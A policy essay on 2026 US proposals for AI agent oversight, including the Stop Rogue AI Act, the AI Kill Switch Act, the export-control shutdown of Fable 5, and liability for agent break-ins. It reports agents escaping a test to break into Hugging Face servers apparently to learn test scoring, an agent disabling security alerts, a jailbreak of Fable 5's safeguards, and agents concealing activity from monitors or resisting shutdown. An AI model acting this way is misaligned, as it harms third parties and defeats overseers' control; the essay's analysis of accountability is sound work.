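A company can cut off an agent quickly only if it knows that the agent exists and has arranged in advance how to stop it. In September 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill in the US House that addresses this. The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the standards agency NIST to write standards for organisations that run AI agents. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the standards would explain how to:

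- keep a continuous inventory of every agent on the organisation's systems;
- verify who built and who operates each agent, without simply trusting the vendor;
- monitor agents in real time for data theft, hijacking and behaviour outside their approved limits;
- allow, deny or revoke an agent's access and actions at any time.

Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, adds that the standards would cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do. NIST would have a year after the bill became law to write the standards.

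The standards would be voluntary for most companies, but federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. That could influence other companies, since a vendor that changes its product for government customers may sell the same version to everyone. Some of the bill's supporters could profit from it. Palo Alto Networks sells network security, and Infoblox, which sells domain name services, praised the bill for promoting standards built on the domain name system.

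An inventory would help when employees leave and nobody remembers which agents they set up. It could also help a company spot an intruder, since any agent missing from the list would deserve attention. It would have helped OpenAI less in June 2026, when staff knew the agents were running but had no clear rule for stopping them. A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require leading AI companies to build the technical capacity to shut down, slow or suspend their systems, as Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports.

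NIST could ask organisations to name a person who can revoke an agent's access at any hour, and to practise doing so. In a drill, staff would revoke a harmless agent's credentials and measure how long it took for every system to refuse them. A company that found one supplier still accepting the agent a day later could fix the problem before an emergency.

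## Government orders to shut a system down

A company may refuse to stop its own AI system or disagree with officials about whether the system is dangerous. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the American government order a shutdown after certain kinds of incidents. The government forced two models offline in June 2026, a month before Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill.

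### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that the administration unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release.

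At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order covered the company's own foreign employees and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The programmer Simon Willison, who was running a script that sent Fable 5 a message every minute, lost access at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's other models kept running, and the error message directed him to one of them, Opus 4.8.

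Commerce relied on export-control law, which normally governs what American companies may send abroad. Under that law, Commerce can privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect at once, with no public rule-making. According to Just Security, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes the June letter as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

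This law probably does not cover using a model over the internet. A foreign customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but not the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by particular countries, including Russia and China, but it restricted foreigners from every country.

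Rozenshtein finds the order's legal basis plausible, but notes that export controls had not traditionally covered remote access, which is why the House had passed a separate bill in January to extend them. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists what the company promised the government, including early access to powerful new models and quick warnings about serious ways around its safeguards. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

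The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the technique was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic tested weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could write the same exploit code. The order cut off legitimate users for more than two weeks and, if Anthropic's tests are right, did little to hinder attackers.

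The episode shows that a government can already get models taken offline without a new law. Two models went offline worldwide in under five hours after a single letter, because the developer was American, had kept the weights to itself and chose to comply. But an export order is badly suited to stopping a rogue agent. It restricts who may use a model, so an agent could keep running on the developer's own servers or for an American customer. The order could also lock out foreign researchers the developer needs to fix the problem.

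### From SB 1047 to the Kill Switch Act

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that did not become law, would have required developers to have a way to fully shut down a large model before they started training it. The requirement would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and only the copies that the developer controlled. The bill would not have given officials an emergency power to order a shutdown.

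Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost regardless of how risky their uses were. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no shutdown requirement. In September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, Newsom issued an executive order to advance the creation of an AI kill switch. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) cites the order along with bills in both houses of Congress.

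### What the Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply only to companies that offer a covered AI system to others, for example through a website, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' earnings. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The bill exempts anyone who offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

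The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. It would also write rules requiring each company to keep the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut down the whole system.

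A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. Outside structured testing, any of these would count:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from software meant to monitor it or shut it down.
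- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing safety restrictions without permission and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

If a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security can order the company to act. The Secretary works through CISA's director and must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement. The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. CISA then checks that it has, inspecting the site if necessary, and the Secretary reports to Congress.

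If the Secretary orders a company to shut down a model, the company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the model must stay off in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and no date on which the order expires.

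A company that breaks the rules could be fined up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions. Even the larger fine may be too small to make the biggest companies obey. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so the maximum fine would be less than 15% of its revenue. But the Secretary can also ask the Attorney General to sue, and disobeying a court would be much riskier than paying a fine.

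The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it, but he will then be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House that Democrats control.

### Who decides, what stops and when

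Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. The Kill Switch Act names the person who decides, but only partly specifies what may be shut down and when a shutdown is justified.

Giving the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to order shutdowns creates a risk of political abuse. The president appoints all the officials involved, and the company's first appeal goes to the person who issued the order. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, points out that when Commerce acted against Anthropic, the company was already in court with the same administration over another dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government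 had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which is a much looser standard than fixing a security flaw. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the motive was political, because Amazon's researchers had in fact found a way past the safeguards.

The sponsors argue that the government needs a clear authority and process of its own. A press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says that Commerce had to use export law "awkwardly". The bill would improve on a confidential letter, because the Secretary would have to find that a defined incident had occurred and explain the decision to Congress. But the bill leaves the export powers in place, so an administration that couldn't meet the new conditions could still try to use those powers instead.

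Congress could add stronger safeguards to the Kill Switch Act, which requires no outside assessment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports letting the government block models that it finds unacceptably risky after considering an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. Congress could also make each order expire after two weeks unless a court renewed it, which would limit abuse without slowing the first response.

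Officials also have to choose what to stop. Feldgoise and colleagues explain that an intervention can be as narrow as disconnecting one chip or as broad as disconnecting a data centre, and that broader ones tend to do more collateral damage. The official giving the order needs to know where the incident is coming from and who can end it with the least disruption.

The bill's sponsors promise in their press release a graduated response, from slowing a system down to shutting it off completely. The bill itself only requires CISA to consider whether companies must be able to slow a model, disable one of its abilities or move customers to a backup. An emergency order must still be proportionate, but a company that had built only a complete off switch might have no milder option.

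The bill's definition of an incident may be too broad in some respects. An OpenAI agent that switched off security alerts in October 2026 arguably subverted a monitoring mechanism, which the bill lists as a form of loss of control. If the model was large enough for the bill to cover, the government could have issued an order even though the harm was small. Proportionality would then be the main limit on what the government could demand. The definition also depends on a system's goal, which nobody can yet determine reliably.

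In other respects the definition is too narrow. The sponsors present the bill as a response to the Hugging Face intrusion and the Fable 5 dispute, but it might not cover either. The intrusion began during structured testing, which the bill excludes. The department could argue that the agents left the test when they entered another company's servers, but OpenAI could reasonably argue the opposite. In the Fable 5 case, people had tricked the model into helping them find software flaws. The bill would cover that only if it counts as the model pursuing an unintended goal.

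Congress could fix the testing problem by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment. The Fable 5 problem is harder to fix, because users regularly find ways around every model's safeguards. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, asks whether the government now has a kill switch for every reported vulnerability. To avoid this, a rule would need to specify how much new ability a flaw must give an attacker to justify a shutdown order. Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a severity scale that includes this measure. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no standard way to assess such risks and no proportionate remedies for them.

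### Hospitals, utilities and attackers

The effect of a shutdown order depends on what each customer is using the model for, which the developer may not know. Suppose a hospital uses a model to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations, and the government orders its developer to shut it down at two in the morning. The pharmacists can do the checks themselves, but more slowly, and there may not be enough of them on the night shift. An electricity company that uses the same model to schedule repairs could probably wait until morning.

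The bill addresses this only partly. CISA must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, and can consider requiring backup systems. But the emergency clause requires only that an order be proportionate to the incident, and doesn't mention harm the shutdown itself might cause. Users are entitled to notice only where practicable, and the notice might reach the hospital after the model has stopped.

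In June, Anthropic's customers could switch to Opus 4.8. An older model would often be good enough for the hospital too, if the staff had tested it and it didn't have the same fault. CISA could require developers to keep such a replacement ready. It could also give hospitals and utilities time to switch when the danger was low enough, for example by stopping a model's coding tools at once but leaving prescription checks running for six more hours.

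Some critics think building a kill switch is itself dangerous. An opinion piece in CyberScoop compares such a switch to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed access for the government. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let unauthorised people exploit that access. Attackers who gained control of an AI system's kill switch could similarly turn off a service that hospitals rely on.

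The comparison is weaker than it looks because the bill leaves the switch with the company and gives the government no technical access to it. Companies that host their own models can already turn them off, as Anthropic did. Still, a single control that stops everything would attract attackers, and a disgruntled employee might use it. The company could require two people to approve a full shutdown, as long as at least two were always on duty.

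Supporters of the bill expect it to help the industry. In the sponsors' press release, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the switch to a car's brakes, which make it possible to drive fast. A hospital might well be more willing to use a model that somebody could stop, but it would also want to know who could stop the model and how much warning the hospital would get.

### Three test cases

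A model that runs only on its developer's servers is the easiest to stop. If an agent using such a model starts hiding its activity from monitoring software, that is a covered incident, and the company could end the agent's access to the model within minutes of an order. The bill would probably apply even if the model were unreleased, because the $500 million test applies to the company. A company that qualifies because of an older model appears to have the same duties for its newer ones.

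The order would not stop an agent that had already moved to a model hosted by somebody else. The government would also have trouble enforcing the order if the company refused to obey. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a data centre's electricity quickly enough, and that a court order is the realistic route. Cutting the power might not even work. In two recent events, backup supplies kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues say current proposals settle who should decide to stop a system but neglect how to do it.

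The bill does little about open-weight models. A developer that only publishes a model's weights may not count as offering it through a hosted service or something similar, and may not earn $500 million from it. If the developer also runs the model for paying customers, an order could shut down that service but not the copies on other people's machines. The bill could separately cover a large cloud company that rents out the same model, but it would not cover a student running a copy at home.

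CISA could try to close this gap when it updates the definitions, since it must consider how developers make their weights available. But extending the shutdown requirement to copies on other people's machines would effectively ban publishing large models, and Congress should decide that openly instead of leaving it to an agency's definitions. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) focuses instead on "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private, and cites break-ins by these models to justify the bill's urgency.

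Orders to shut down foreign models could be hard to enforce. The bill's definitions don't mention nationality, and they value computing power at American prices wherever the training took place, so a Chinese company with enough revenue could fall under the bill. The government could fine the company if it had offices or bank accounts in the United States, but a company with neither could ignore the order and keep its model running in China. The government could still act against American cloud companies that hosted the model, but this wouldn't stop an agent using the servers in China.

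Other governments face the same difficulty with American models. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. A British law could make companies keep a switch for servers in Britain, but it couldn't be enforced against an agent running on servers in Virginia unless the developer or the American government cooperated. The June order also showed how much other countries depend on decisions made in Washington. British customers lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else, and their government had no say in the decision.

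## Who is liable when an agent exceeds its authority

At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested replacing the words "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the Hugging Face intrusion. He said the result would read like an indictment containing the defendant's own confession (Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

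An OpenAI employee who found Hugging Face log-ins, wrote that using them was probably unauthorised and then used them anyway would have committed a crime. OpenAI might be guilty as well, because American federal courts treat an employee's intent as the company's if she broke the law in the course of her job and at least partly to benefit the company. Hugging Face could also claim compensation from her or, more usefully, from OpenAI.

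None of this follows automatically when the intruder is software. A program can't be guilty of a crime or owe anyone money, so there is no guilt or debt to pass on to the company. Kolt notes that the American restatement of agency law treats programs as "instrumentalities" of the people who use them. Courts therefore have to look at what people at the company did, knew or intended. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who makes the same comparison as Ohm. He writes that OpenAI would be liable for an employee's break-in, but that the law treats an agent's break-in very differently, "at least for now".

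### A break-in that nobody ordered

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Its central offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond what was authorised, and obtaining information. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised.

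A fraudster who tells an agent to break into a bank easily meets this test, because the agent is only his tool. In the Hugging Face case, however, nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack, and the company did not link them to the intrusion until a week after it ended. Prosecutors would struggle to name a person who intended the access. Leonard Bailey, who once ran the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under current law.

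Michael Zweiback, a former prosecutor who led a federal cybercrime section in Los Angeles, says in Tucker (2026), *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, that the government has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. The CFAA does punish recklessness, but only in causing damage. Suppose a hacker breaks into a hospital's computer to copy a file, ignoring an obvious risk that he will crash it. If it crashes, he has recklessly caused damage, but prosecutors still have to prove that he meant to break in.

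Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He told eNCA that OpenAI would have to be at least reckless, which he defined as being substantially certain that the crime would happen and going ahead anyway. The usual standard in criminal law is lower, and a person is reckless if he consciously ignores a serious and unjustified risk. OpenAI comes closer to meeting that standard, because its staff had already seen agents misusing the company's own systems and continued the tests. But this kind of recklessness is not the same as intending to enter Hugging Face's servers.

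Prosecutors could try to combine what different employees knew to show what the company knew. A federal appeals court allowed this in a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, and it could matter here because different teams at OpenAI had seen different parts of the problem. Other courts have been reluctant to establish intent this way. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that OpenAI's staff knew about the attack on Hugging Face, even when their knowledge is combined.

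The officials who would bring such a case have shown little interest in doing so. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should go after people who create models to commit crimes. Attorney General Todd Blanche said only that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who breaks criminal law. Tucker reports that the FBI had not announced an investigation.

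### Whether repeated incidents amount to knowledge

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the company involved in the first incident could say it didn't know its agents might do this. He thinks a company that keeps running such agents after the second, third or fourth incident is acting knowingly.

This argument depends on when companies learned about the earlier incidents. By July 2026 agents had already carried out several break-ins, but none was public, so OpenAI could claim to be the first company in Kajunju's sense, although its own warnings from May and June weaken that claim. A company whose agents broke into a stranger's servers in November could not make the same claim.

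A defence lawyer would answer that knowing about a risk is different from knowing about a particular intrusion. Suppose a company runs agents ten million times a year, and one run in a million ends in an intrusion. The company can expect about ten intrusions, but it doesn't know which computers the agents will enter or when, and it may be trying hard to prevent them all. A car maker can be just as certain that people will die in its cars next year, but it isn't charged with murder. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, says in Tucker that even if an agent does something intentionally, it will be hard to attribute that intention to the company.

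The defence has the stronger argument under the CFAA as it stands, because the statute requires intent to access a computer and Kajunju's argument is about awareness of a danger. That would change if a company deliberately kept itself ignorant, because American courts treat a person as knowing something if he believed it was very probably true and took steps to avoid confirming it. An executive who suspected that agents were breaking into other companies' systems and ordered staff to stop reading the logs could not safely plead ignorance.

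Kajunju's argument is stronger in a civil case, where a claimant usually needs to show only that the company should have foreseen the harm. Calo expects foreseeability will become easier to show, because such harm has begun to happen.

### Suing for damages

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company would not take legal action for now and asked lawmakers to work out a legal framework for this kind of risk. If the company did sue under the CFAA, it would face the same problem of intent, because the act lets victims sue only someone who has violated it. It would need another legal basis for its claim, or a court willing to extend one by analogy.

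| Route | What Hugging Face would have to prove | Who would pay | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer liability | An employee did wrong within the scope of the job | The employer, even if it was careful | Software is not an employee |
| Negligence | Carelessness caused a foreseeable loss of a kind the law compensates | Whoever was careless | Courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss |
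| Product liability | A defective product caused injury or property damage | The maker or seller | OpenAI was testing the models, not selling them |
| Liability for animals | The keeper had a wild animal, or knew that a tame one was dangerous | The keeper | An agent is not an animal |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The activity is highly dangerous even with care, and caused physical harm | Whoever carried it on | Nobody suffered physical harm |

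### If the agent were an employee

An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. An English judge described the limit in 1834, in a case about a servant who knocked a man down with his master's cart. The master would be liable if the servant had taken a detour while on his master's business, but not if he was on "a frolic of his own".

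American courts now ask whether the employee was doing assigned work, or work under the employer's control. If she was pursuing something independent and did not intend to serve the employer, she was outside the scope of her job. If a courier crashes while speeding to finish her deliveries, her employer is liable, even if the company handbook forbids speeding. If she borrows the van for a weekend at the beach and crashes there, the employer usually isn't liable.

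An employee can therefore exceed her authority and still be within the scope of her employment. This matters for Ohm's comparison because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while working on a test that OpenAI had set, and METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. An employee who broke into another company to do better at an assigned task would look more like the speeding courier than the one at the beach. OpenAI could reasonably respond that cheating defeats the purpose of a test and so cannot serve the employer. But a salesman who bribes customers to meet his target also defeats the target's purpose, and his employer may still have to pay.

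A court would have to extend the doctrine of vicarious liability to software. The argument for doing so is that the company chose the task, ran the agent and expected to gain from its work. The test of purpose would have to change because nobody can reliably determine what an agent was trying to achieve. A court could instead ask whether the agent acted in the course of a task the company had given it, and could usually determine this from the logs.

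Treating an AI agent as an ordinary legal agent rather than an employee could leave the victim worse off. Kolt cites the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who points out that a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. Agency law would then protect the company in the cases where the AI agent had gone furthest beyond its authority.

### Carelessness and defective products

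In a negligence case, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this caused its loss. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told eNCA that judges and juries can apply existing standards of care in product design, though nobody has yet worked out what those standards require of a company whose agent escapes.

American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand wrote this as a formula in 1947: a defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it reduces the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that properly isolating a hacking test costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a break-in from 10% to 2%, and that a break-in would cost its victims $50 million. The precaution prevents an average of $4 million in losses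 (8% of $50 million), so a company that skips it is negligent under this formula.

Hugging Face would have good evidence against OpenAI, which had switched off some safeguards, set impossible tasks, let the tests continue after the June alert and restarted them after the July repairs. OpenAI could say it did not anticipate an escape, but its agents had already reached the internet in May.

The kind of loss might be a bigger obstacle. Many American courts refuse to award negligence damages for financial losses unless the claimant has also suffered injury or property damage. Hugging Face paid for an investigation and replaced its log-ins, and the agents copied some of its code but damaged nothing. A hospital would have a much easier case if an agent had crashed its systems during an operation.

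Negligence can also make more than one company liable. At Anthropic and Meta, mistakes in test environments supplied by the contractor Irregular left models connected to the internet. A victim could sue both the contractor and the developer, and a court could divide the damages between them according to fault. The victim would first have to find out what each company did, which is difficult when the companies hold the records.

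Product liability puts less weight on how careful the company was. The claimant has to show that a product was defective when it left the maker and that the defect caused the harm. The defect can be in the product's design, manufacture or warnings. Bystanders can sue, so it wouldn't matter that Hugging Face had bought nothing. But these rules apply to products on the market, and OpenAI was still testing its models internally. American courts also disagree about whether software is a product at all.

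Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who chaired the September hearing, has tried to settle that last question with the AI LEAD Act, which he introduced in 2025 with the Democrat Dick Durbin. The bill would apply product liability to AI systems. A Senate Judiciary Committee summary lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous products. Private claimants and the federal and state attorneys general could sue. The European Union has already gone further, with new product liability rules that expressly cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026. Those rules compensate only individuals, so a company like Hugging Face would get nothing.

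An agent that exceeds its authority can harm its own user. DWT (2026), a law firm, gives the example of someone who tells an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. The firm considers it an open question who would be liable for this under S. 5051, a Senate bill on consumers' AI agents. The hotel did nothing wrong and may well be entitled to its money, in which case the user would have to recover it from the developer, whose terms of service probably limit such claims.

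### Dogs, tigers and dangerous activities

Animals cause harm without anyone ordering them to, and they can't pay for it, so the law has long had rules for their keepers. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that AI companies are in a similar position to a tiger's owner. If you own a tiger and leave its cage unlocked, he said, you are responsible for what it does because you knew what it could do.

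Nelson's example describes negligence. The traditional rule for wild animals is stricter and makes the tiger's owner pay even if he locked the cage and a storm broke it open. Under the traditional rule for dogs, the owner is strictly liable only if he knew, or had reason to know, that his dog was unusually dangerous, perhaps because it had already bitten someone. Many American states now make owners pay for the first bite too. The traditional dog rule is close to Kajunju's argument that only the first company can plead ignorance. A court that compared agents to dogs would probably excuse the first break-in and make the company pay for later ones, while a court that compared them to tigers would make it pay for all of them.

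Jordi Weinstock, who teaches law at Harvard, sorts agents in a similar way in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*. He rates them by how dangerous they are and by how "domesticated" they are, meaning how firmly somebody controls and answers for them. An airline's chatbot is a Pomeranian, which does little harm and has an obvious owner. A military AI system is a pit bull, which is dangerous but has an owner who can train it. An agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code is a fox, which nobody controls but which does limited harm. A wolf is dangerous and nobody controls it, so if one emptied people's cryptocurrency wallets, the victims would have nobody to sue.

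By that measure, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were pit bulls, because OpenAI owned the models and could stop them even after they had escaped from their test. Weinstock's wolves could arise if agents created other agents through thousands of layers, until nobody could trace the harm to a person. A liability rule would not compensate the victim in that case unless there were a fund or an insurer to pay.

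American law also imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The claimant must show that the activity is uncommon and carries a high risk of physical harm even when people take reasonable care. Testing an AI system's ability to hack might qualify if an escaped agent shut down a power grid. The Hugging Face intrusion would not qualify, because it caused no physical harm. Using ordinary office agents probably wouldn't qualify either, since so many companies already do it.

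### "Rogue" as an excuse

One objection to the word "rogue" is that it gives the company an excuse by making an intrusion sound like something that happened to the company. Hawley, whose hearing had "Rogue AI" in its title, criticized the excuse rather than the word. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hawley said that as soon as AI executives admit their product is out of control, "the very next words" are that they are not responsible for it.

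In a 2024 Canadian case over wrong advice from Air Canada's chatbot about a discounted fare, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and made the airline pay. The argument would also fail under most of the civil rules above. An employer can be liable for harm caused by an employee who disobeyed instructions, and a tiger's keeper is liable for the harm it does when it escapes.

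"Rogue" is still useful for describing what an agent did, because it separates a break-in that a company ordered, which is a crime, from one that it failed to prevent, which usually isn't. The word is misleading only if people think it settles who should pay. In a negligence case, the company would still have to explain why it couldn't have foreseen or stopped the break-in.

### What Kolt takes from agency law

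Another possibility is to discipline the agent itself. Kolt draws on agency law and economics to consider whether the methods that principals use on human agents would work on software. Economists study what happens when an agent knows more than the principal and wants different things. Because the principal cannot check everything without losing the benefit of delegating, agency law gives the agent general duties, such as loyalty and telling the principal about important facts, so that the principal doesn't have to write a rule for every situation.

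The law also limits delegation. A human agent may appoint a subagent only if she reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when she can't reach the principal. She is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. An AI agent that starts other agents can't bear that responsibility, so any liability has to fall on a person or company further up the chain of delegation.

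Kolt doubts that the usual ways of enforcing these duties would work on an AI agent:

- **Incentives.** A bonus or a fine works on people because they want money, and an AI agent doesn't necessarily want any. A developer could train one to care about its own wealth, but this would create the conflict of interest that agency law is meant to prevent. An agent that valued its own freedom might resist being switched off.
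- **Monitoring.** Agents may work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to follow. Kolt cites the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who point out the oddity of asking humans to supervise systems designed to outperform them. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they may have the same faults.
- **Enforcement.** A principal can dismiss a human agent, sue her or damage her reputation. Stopping an AI agent may be expensive if a business depends on it, and the agent may resist. Fines, prison and disgrace have no obvious effect on software.

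Kolt adds that incentives may address the wrong problem, since AI agents often cause harm through incompetence rather than disloyalty. Incompetence explains why an agent books a hotel for the wrong month, but it is a much weaker explanation for the 2026 break-ins, which took considerable skill. His doubts about monitoring are better supported, since Anthropic found that one of its own monitors had accepted a model's mistaken reasoning.

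These doubts are a good reason to penalise companies, which do respond to losing money and can retrain an agent or cut off its access. Kolt wants to divide liability among those who design, operate and use AI agents. Arbel and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising AIs directly, but their scheme requires first giving AIs assets to lose.

Judging companies also avoids having to determine what an agent intended. Kolt cites a proposal by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin to use objective standards when holding people responsible for AI agents. A court would compare the agent's conduct with what the law expects of a reasonable person, just as it judges a careless driver's conduct regardless of what the driver was thinking.

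### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have proposed changing the CFAA so that it covers break-ins by agents. According to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, their AI Agent Accountability Act has separate tests for the two kinds of company:

- An operator, or deployer, would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
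- A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent was able to hack, and failed to take reasonable precautions to prevent it.

Operators and developers would both face criminal and civil liability. The federal and state attorneys general could pursue those who commit, attempt or conspire to commit hacking offences under the CFAA. Victims could presumably sue too, since the CFAA already lets them sue violators. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

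The developer test would fit the Hugging Face intrusion fairly well. OpenAI knew that its models could hack, because it was measuring how well they did it. The dispute would be over whether its precautions were reasonable, much as in a negligence case. The operator test is harder to meet because, although OpenAI was also operating the agents, a prosecutor would have to prove that the company knew what they would do.

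Dividing the tests this way makes sense because a shop that uses an agent to answer customers can't be expected to know how well the model can hack, while the developer can test for it. But if the shop's owner sees the agent trying passwords on a competitor's website and leaves it running, the operator test would apply to him.

Accounts of the standard for developers differ. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan as holding AI firms liable for "reckless" design and users liable for reckless deployment. A developer that "should have known" of a danger may only have been careless. Making a careless company pay damages is ordinary law, but imprisoning its executives for carelessness would be unusual and harsh. Congress could use the "should have known" standard for damages and require recklessness for crimes.

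The senators "announced" the bill on 1 October in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that day that they had introduced it, while LaCasse reported a day later that they were planning to. Even if passed, the bill could not make the July intrusion a crime, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

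Bailey doubts that such an amendment would help, because laws like the CFAA are supposed to be neutral about technology. Congress could meet his objection by making it a crime to recklessly release any software that breaks into computers. That would also cover a researcher who let a computer worm escape.

Ohm would rely more on private claims. He suggested letting consumers sue AI developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent carries out a cyberattack. He also recommended strict liability for serious injuries or deaths connected to such an incident.

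### Lawsuits and voluntary commitments

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build. He has opposed the liability exemption that he says AI companies are asking for. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, also argues that existing liability law works better than regulation.

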